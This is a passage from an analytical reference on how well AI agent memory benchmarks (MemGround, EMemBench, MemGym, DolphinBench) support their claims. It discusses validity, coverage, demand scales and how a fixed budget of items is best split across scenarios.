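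His main example is legal research, with invented figures. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a second, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from an application that searches a legal database. Both results can be true while a fifth of the final memos are seriously wrong, if the application misses a decisive case in 20% of searches. The first study involved no searching and the second counted only made-up citations, so together they don't show that memos checked by lawyers are reliable.

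In a similar case with real products, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted sources. An evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, found that two leading tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Studies of memory could have the same gap. One might find that systems with high MemGround scores also answer more questions about other stories. Another might find that coding agents that apply more of a project's earlier decisions produce fewer wrong invoices. Together, these findings wouldn't link MemGround scores to invoice errors, because the first study measures how well systems answer questions, while the second depends on agents applying earlier decisions without being reminded of them.

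A chain can also fail when the studies match on all five points. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of errors on average, but 99% of those from a low-scoring application and 81% of those from a high-scoring one, whose errors are harder to spot. The average would suggest that lawyers miss 10% of the high-scoring application's errors, when they actually miss 19%.

Reynolds then imagines an Ontario law firm that skips the chain and tests one application on its own past requests. In 200 requests about termination clauses, 38 drafts contain a serious defect before review and only one does after it, so the firm can be reasonably confident that the defect rate after review is within its 3% limit. In 200 requests about notice periods, 18 memos are still defective after review, so the firm shouldn't use the application for those. The firm bases its decision on this local study instead of the benchmark, and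 the study doesn't confirm that the benchmark was right. The electricity company could do the same with a few dozen closed billing tasks, using MemGround at most to decide which memory systems to try.

### What Evaluation Cards ask authors to report

Most readers never see such distinctions because they see only a benchmark's score in a table. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public website in *EVALUATION CARDS* that shows scores next to information about the benchmark they came from. They based the website on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviews with 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy work.

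The review also produced a long checklist for authors, and several of its questions concern coverage:

- How well do the items represent the intended range of tasks, and what gaps remain?
- Which settings and groups of users does the evaluation represent poorly, and how does that limit the conclusions?
- What connects performance on the test to performance in real use?
- Which uses of the results should readers avoid?

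If Ding and colleagues had answered these questions, readers could have seen the limits of using three games before the end of the paper. The website covers only part of the checklist. It has fields for a benchmark's known limitations and out-of-scope uses, which software extracts from published documents.

Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only three of the 28 fields of information they look for (10.7%). This may understate how much benchmark authors document. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching record of extracted documentation, so the low median probably reflects unfinished extraction as well as missing information.

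The cards have no grades or pass marks, and an author can leave fields empty. An empty field can reveal an omission, but a benchmark with a completed card might still have badly chosen tasks.

### A justification that MemGround could give today

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a four-step procedure from educational testing that suits this case. The designer defines the intended inference, lists the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to fit the evidence.

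MemGround concludes in its abstract that current models struggle with several kinds of memory in interactive environments. That conclusion requires, at least, that low scores reflect poor memory and that the three games are typical of interactive environments. Nobody has shown that the games are typical. It is also doubtful that low scores reflect poor memory, because the models never read much of the evidence. On *Type Help*, GPT-5.2 opened only 14.6% of the files, and Gemini, which opened the most, opened 50.9%.

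After that narrowing, an honest justification might read as follows:

MemGround measures how well a language model answers questions about a story after reading it in parts or exploring it. It consists of logs from three role-playing campaigns and two detective games. Each run is a single session of text, and the benchmark does not cover images, later sessions, deletion on request or work tasks. The logs use relatively new rule systems, which models are less likely to know. Of the detective games, *No Case* requires the player to put testimony in order, and *Type Help* requires the player to combine files to find more. Other games might have served equally well. Annotators played the games and recorded how the clues depend on one another, and a second group checked their work. The detective games supply 73 of the 482 questions and test writing to memory during a task, combining many fragments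 and reconstructing a sequence. *Type Help* also tests updating. The scores have not yet been compared with those of human players, other memory tests or results at work. Each model played each game once, and a wrong answer may mean that the model forgot a clue, never found it or misunderstood it.

This would support the narrower claim that no model answered more than 45% of the questions correctly on the two detective games, with or without a memory system. The best result was Claude's 12 out of 27 on *No Case*. The claim is not very interesting, and it no longer includes memory as the cause, but none of the objections raised so far would apply to it. Developers could still learn from it that these games were far from solved in early 2026.

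The most useful next study would measure how much of the failure is due to memory. The designers could ask each model the 73 questions on the detective games twice, once with only the fragments each answer requires and once with none. For five models that makes 730 short answers, which would take little compute compared with runs of up to 1,000 steps. They could then compare both results with the answers given after play, counting only questions whose fragments the model had opened.

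Suppose the models got 85% of those questions right with the fragments in front of them, 10% without them, and 50% after play. The 35-point drop between having the fragments and answering after play would be good evidence that the models lose information during a game. If they got only 50% with the fragments in front of them, the questions would be too hard to reveal much about memory. A high score without the fragments would suggest that the models already knew the plot.

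A study of real work would support a more valuable claim, but testing whether a score predicts how well a model handles invoices is of little use until we know what the score measures. The cheaper study also would not extend the claim to other games, which would take more scenarios.

### Whether this would stop small teams from publishing

One objection is that only large laboratories could meet such demands. The burden would certainly fall on universities, since academics with no industry co-authors wrote about half of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, and companies alone wrote only 33. If validation became a condition of publication, the field might lose cheap, inventive tests like MemGround and keep only those that companies choose to fund.

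The objection is a strong reason not to require predictive evidence from everyone. A small team usually has no access to a company's projects, and Reynolds himself argues that developers and the organisations that use their systems each hold evidence the other lacks. The objection is much weaker against the first three kinds of justification, which take a few days of thought and no computing. Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they ask authors to explain the items they skip.

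The effort needed to justify a small set of tasks also depends on how broad the claim is. A team needs little evidence beyond its scores if it writes only about three games, but a great deal if it writes about agent memory in general. Reynolds makes the same point about his law firm, which could start with a light check of old files if it accepted a similarly narrow use.

A weakness of this reply, which Reynolds concedes for his own method, is that people can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes. A claim narrow enough to be safe may interest nobody, and authors reasonably fear that reviewers will reject a paper with such a limited claim in its abstract. Conferences could help by judging a benchmark partly on what others can do with it. If a small team releases every answer and a record of what each model had read, a company with real projects can run the expensive study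 later.

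## How designers can widen coverage and what it costs

Designers can widen their tests instead of narrowing their claims. They can add more games or other kinds of work, choose tasks to fill gaps in difficulty, or have the agent act on what it remembers instead of answering questions about it.

### More games of the same kind

Writing questions by hand for each new game is slow, and a question about something one agent saw may make no sense for an agent that played differently. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using a program to write questions about each agent's own play. The benchmark uses 15 text adventures, including *Zork*, and one visual game, *Crafter*, in which the agent must survive in an open world.

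The agent plays for up to 200 steps while the program logs every observation and action, plus details such as the agent's exact position. The program then fills in question templates from the log. It uses one template to generate questions about what the agent did a certain number of steps before some event, and looks up the answers in the log. The same agent then answers about 80 questions generated this way.

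Several controls keep the scores comparable. Every agent gets the same templates, with at most two questions from each. Some questions are about things that never happened, so the right reply is "not answerable". The program can restrict questions to the first 50 steps, so agents with longer runs don't face harder ones. In a separate mode, GPT-4.1 plays each text game once and every system answers questions about that run. A walkthrough is little help with most questions because it can't show, for example, what an agent was carrying at step 120 of its own run.

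The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Games | Model | In context | With A-MEM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 49.9 | +0.2 |
| Text | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8 | 51.4 | +10.6 |
| Text | Qwen3-32B | 44.9 | 51.9 | +7.0 |
| Visual | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 42.1 | −1.7 |
| Visual | Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.2 | 36.3 | +1.1 |
| Visual | InternVL3.5-38B | 32.0 | 34.9 | +2.9 |

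A-MEM helped the two open models a good deal in text games, but no model gained much in the visual game, *Crafter*. Images may not explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 is the only model with results for both kinds of game, and A-MEM made little difference to it in either. Mem0 lowered all three models' scores in the text games by between 3 and 13 points. It can't process images, so Li and colleagues couldn't test it on *Crafter*.

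They also list scores for each text game, which average a few points lower than the main results and so apparently come from different runs. GPT-5.1 scored from 34.2% to 55.8% and Qwen2.5 from 26.1% to 46.6%. GPT-5.1 did better on 12 of the 15 games, with an average lead of 7.5 points across all 15. Of the 455 possible sets of three games, 24 would have put Qwen2.5 ahead. The results for these sets range from a 3-point lead for Qwen2.5 to a 20-point lead for GPT-5.1. Testing on three games would therefore usually have shown which model was better, but not by how much.

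Much of this spread may come from the questions rather than the games. With 80 questions per game, chance alone would make the gap between the two models vary across games with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the observed standard deviation is 9. Adding games reduces the error from both sources.

It is also cheap. One configuration using GPT-5.1 costs about $15 and takes 15 hours for all the text games, or $5 and five hours for the visual game. Adding a new game still takes some work, because questions about space and time need templates that fit that game.

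However, 15 games with the same templates cover few more demands than one game does. Every run is a single short session, and many questions ask for details that nobody would need, such as an exact count at a particular step. Eleven people who played the text games answered only 23% of the questions correctly from memory, and still only 66% with the log open and a minute per question.

### More kinds of work

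*MemGym* has five tracks: customer service with tools, research, repairing code in a repository, answering questions about past debugging, and operating websites. All five use the same interface, so a developer can connect a memory system once and test it on every track. Before each step, the memory system receives the agent's history and returns a filtered version, which the model uses to act.

The score is the memory gain:

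memory gain = success with memory − success without memory

Both runs use the same model and tasks, so much of the effect of a weakness such as poor code repair cancels out. But the *MemGym* paper warns that the gain is "not a clean ablation of memory as an independent capability", because memory also changes what the agent does next. For example, if a summary leads the billing agent to open a different file, the agent may run into an easier or harder problem, and the resulting difference will count as a memory effect.

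On repository coding, adding a running summary lowered success by 0 to 3 points, depending on the model. The paper attributes this to the agent's ability to reread the files. On customer service, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 50.0% to 58.7% with a plain summary and from 57.6% to 60.1% with a structured one. The two baselines differ by 7.6 points, almost as much as the larger gain, even though both measure the same model without memory on the same 288 tasks. As a result, the plain summary shows the larger gain even though the structured one has the higher success rate. Designers who use paired scores should run the baseline several times, because chance variation in a single run can reverse the ranking.

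The average also hides a loss in one domain. With the structured summary, the agent completed seven more tasks for the airline and two more for the phone company but two fewer for the shop, a net gain of seven tasks, or 2.5 points. On these results, an airline might reasonably buy the system, but a shop would have no reason to.

Dividing results this finely leaves few tasks in each group. In one comparison on the website track, success in an email app rose from 4 of 20 tasks to 9 with the structured summary. Even if five tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16.

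Each new track can also bring its own confounds. Some website runs began by replaying the start of a recorded run. Of 140 tasks, the agent completed 43 without memory or replay, 48 with replay alone, and 54 with replay and a structured summary. Without the replay-only result, readers would have attributed all 11 extra successes to memory, although replay may account for five of them. Tracks are also hard to compare because the main coding results use Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the customer-service and website results use Haiku.

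*MemGym* didn't test any memory strategy on all five of its tracks. It tested A-MEM, which has the same first author as *MemGym*, only on the research track and the debugging questions. A-MEM came first on the hardest version of both, but these results can't show whether it would help an agent repair code or use a website.

Cost is one reason for such gaps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one episode costs $2.10 for repository coding, $1.50 for websites, $0.40 for customer service and $0.15 for research. Running a hundred episodes of each costs about $420, and testing five strategies with three random seeds raises this to about $6,300. Coding accounts for half of the total, so dropping it would save the most money, but it is the track closest to the billing project.

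*MemGym* trains a small model to predict whether shortening the history would change the agent's behaviour, to try to avoid expensive coding runs. The model's AUROC is the probability that it rates a harmless shortening as safer than a harmful one (0.5 is chance). It was 0.985 on new coding examples but close to chance overall on unfamiliar memory strategies and websites. The model therefore saves money mainly on the kinds of work for which designers have already paid for many runs.

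### Choosing tasks by demand level

Adding tracks doesn't guarantee a good range of difficulty within each one. In the research track, keyword search was the best strategy for questions that depend on a chain of three or four facts, but it ranked fourth for chains of five or six, where A-MEM led. A test with only short chains would have made keyword search look like the best choice overall.

One way to avoid this is to rate each task's demands first and then choose tasks that fill the gaps. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for general abilities in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (the task doesn't require the ability at all) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question one level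 higher.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is rated higher. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science, for instance, was 4.3. Adding many hard questions would lower its average score but should leave its ability score about the same.

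The ratings also predicted which questions a model would get right. The table gives the AUROC for three prediction methods, averaged over the models and weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

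Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 2025 version instead gives AUROC, which isn't the share of correct predictions. For GPT-4o, it was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. Despite this discrepancy, the advantage of demand ratings was largest on new benchmarks, the case that matters most to anyone extrapolating from games to work.

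None of the 18 scales measures long-term memory. Zhou and colleagues intended others to add scales, and designers could add some that rate memory demands in the same way. The levels below for three of these demands are this reference's own suggestion.

| Level | Updating | Combining | Noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing changes | The task needs no earlier record | The request contains the fact |
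| 1 | One change, clearly announced | One record | The request asks for the fact in the record's own words |
| 2 | Several changes, each clearly announced | Two or three records | The request asks for the fact in other words |
| 3 | The old value appears more often than the new one | About ten records | The request only touches on the same topic |
| 4 | A change makes another fact wrong, and nobody mentions it | Thirty or more records | Nothing in the request resembles the record |

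Adding a discount after the switch to thousandths of a cent would rate about 1 for updating, 1 for combining and 4 for noticing. MemGround's question about the failed ritual would rate about 0 for updating, 1 for combining and 1 for noticing, which makes it easy to see what the question leaves out.

The suggested levels count features of the task instead of estimating how many people would succeed, because what is hard to remember differs between people and software. The levels would still need testing to check that two people rate a task similarly and that success falls as the level rises. The research track gives some support for the combining scale, because every memory strategy in its main results scored lower on longer chains.

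### Testing memory through action

Question-answering benchmarks rarely reach the top of the noticing scale. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests agents on tasks instead. It contains several years of simulated messages from a startup chief executive, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager, about 500,000 tokens for each. After processing a user's messages, the agent carries out 200 tasks for that person in simulated apps such as email and calendars.

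In one task, the chief executive writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." Months earlier, she had mentioned that she goes to Blue Bottle when she is out early enough. The agent passes only if it orders from Blue Bottle. This is closer to the billing agent's problem than a question about her favourite café would be. However, the words "out early" appear in both messages, which makes the earlier one easier for a search system to find. On the scale above, the task might rate 2 or 3 for noticing.

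Rathi and colleagues checked every task by running GPT-5.6-Luna on it four times. The model had to succeed in both runs with the relevant messages and fail in both runs without them. This removes tasks that are impossible or need no memory, but it can still let through tasks that the model sometimes guesses correctly. If the model could guess the answer a quarter of the time, it would still fail both runs without the messages in 56% of checks (0.75²).

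The checks also create a confound, because GPT-5.6-Luna is one of the models that the benchmark ranks. They removed any task it couldn't do when given the right messages but kept tasks that only the other models find difficult. This selection may explain part of its lead over them.

The table shows the share of the 600 tasks that each combination completed. Hermes and Claude Code are agent software that runs the model.

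| Memory system | Hermes, GPT-5.6-Luna | Hermes, MiniMax M3 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 65.7% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | 47.8% | 32.3% |
| Honcho | 68.5% | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | 41.0% | – |
| Supermemory | 59.2% | 20.0% | – |

Mem0 came first in both Hermes columns, and Honcho came first in the Claude Code column. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, though they report Honcho's lead. The two systems differ by 13, 3 and 21 tasks out of 600, and none of these differences is clearly beyond chance. The evidence that the benefit of memory depends on the agent is much stronger. Mem0 added 5 points over built-in memory for GPT-5.6-Luna and 21 for MiniMax M3.

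They also require every result to include cost and response time. The thirteen results above cost about $6,400 in total, and the three with Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 71% of that.

*DolphinBench* has only three scenarios, the same number as MemGround, and its main results combine them. It tests memory in a more useful way, but it is no better at showing whether results would hold for a nurse or a lawyer. Agents also read the whole history before the first task, so unlike in MemoryArena, what they do in one task doesn't affect what they need to remember in the next.

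### How to divide 120 items

Suppose a team can write 120 items to compare memory systems X and Y. It could write 40 for each of three scenarios, or 10 for each of twelve. The generalisability formula used earlier for MemGround rests on the same idea as this one, which gives the error in X's average lead over Y:

error variance = a / S + b / N

S is the number of scenarios and N is the total number of items. The first term covers differences between scenarios, and the second covers luck in the choice of items. If X's true lead varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, a = 100, which is close to the value estimated from MemGround's scores after the rough correction for question noise. If each item scores 0 or 100 and the systems get different results on 36% of items, b is about 3,600.

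With three scenarios, the error variance is 100/3 + 3,600/120 = 63, and the standard error is its square root, 8.0 points. With twelve scenarios, the variance is 100/12 + 3,600/120 = 38, and the standard error is 6.2 points. If X is 10 points better overall, the team would pick Y by mistake about 10% of the time with three scenarios and about 5% with twelve.

Twelve scenarios are therefore better for a claim about agent memory in general. Three are better for measuring how X and Y differ within each scenario, because the standard error there is 9.5 points with 40 items but 19 with 10. Three are also better for a company that wants to know about exactly three projects of its own. If X's lead hardly varied between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 10, the overall standard error would be 5.7 points with three scenarios and 5.5 with twelve, and there would be little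 reason to build the other nine.

Building a scenario usually takes much more work than writing an item. If a scenario takes 40 units of work and an item takes one, the twelve-scenario test takes 600 units and the three-scenario test takes 240. The table compares other ways to use the same 600 units.

| Design | Cost | Standard error for new scenarios | Standard error within one scenario | Chance of picking the worse system |
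|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scenarios × 40 items | 240 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 12 × 10 | 600 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 5% |
| 3 × 160 | 600 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6% |
| 8 × 35 | 600 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 2% |

For the same money, eight scenarios with 35 items each work better than twelve with 10 each, because the team spends less on building scenarios and more on items. Hardy and colleagues advise spreading tasks over more benchmarks, but they assume that the number of tasks is fixed. A team with a fixed budget may do better to stop adding scenarios sooner.

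Neither 120-item design can measure all eight memory demands from earlier with much precision. Each demand would have 15 items, and chance variation in the choice of items would alone give a standard error of 15 points, so only a lead of about 30 points could be distinguished from chance. With four demands of 30 items each, the standard error would still be 11 points. The team should probably test only a few demands, with more items for each, and state which ones it left out. It should also spread each demand over several scenarios, to avoid MemGround's problem of having one game for each tier.

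### A profile by demand before any total

However designers widen a benchmark, they should report a score for each demand before the total. GPT-5.1's results on the text games in *EMemBench* illustrate the need for separate scores.

| Kind of question | In context | With A-MEM |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Connecting several facts | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| Finding patterns | 30.7 | 21.0 |
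| Places and directions | 34.5 | 46.0 |
| Order of events | 54.1 | 62.7 |
| Causes and logic | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Things that never happened | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| All questions | 49.7 | 49.9 |

A-MEM made GPT-5.1 much worse at looking up single facts and much better at recognising that something never happened, but the totals were about the same with and without A-MEM.

Any total also depends on how many questions of each kind the designers wrote, which may have little to do with how often each kind comes up at work. A company with a profile of its agent's memory use can apply its own weights. If 70% of that use is looking up single facts and 30% is putting events in order, GPT-5.1 scores 70 in context and 55 with A-MEM. If the use is split evenly between recognising things that never happened and putting events in order, the scores are 51 and 68, respectively.

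Each row should show the number of items, the margin of error and, where there are enough items, separate results for each scenario. A demand the benchmark doesn't test should still have a row, marked "not tested". Otherwise a hospital looking for results on deleting a patient's data might assume the total includes them.
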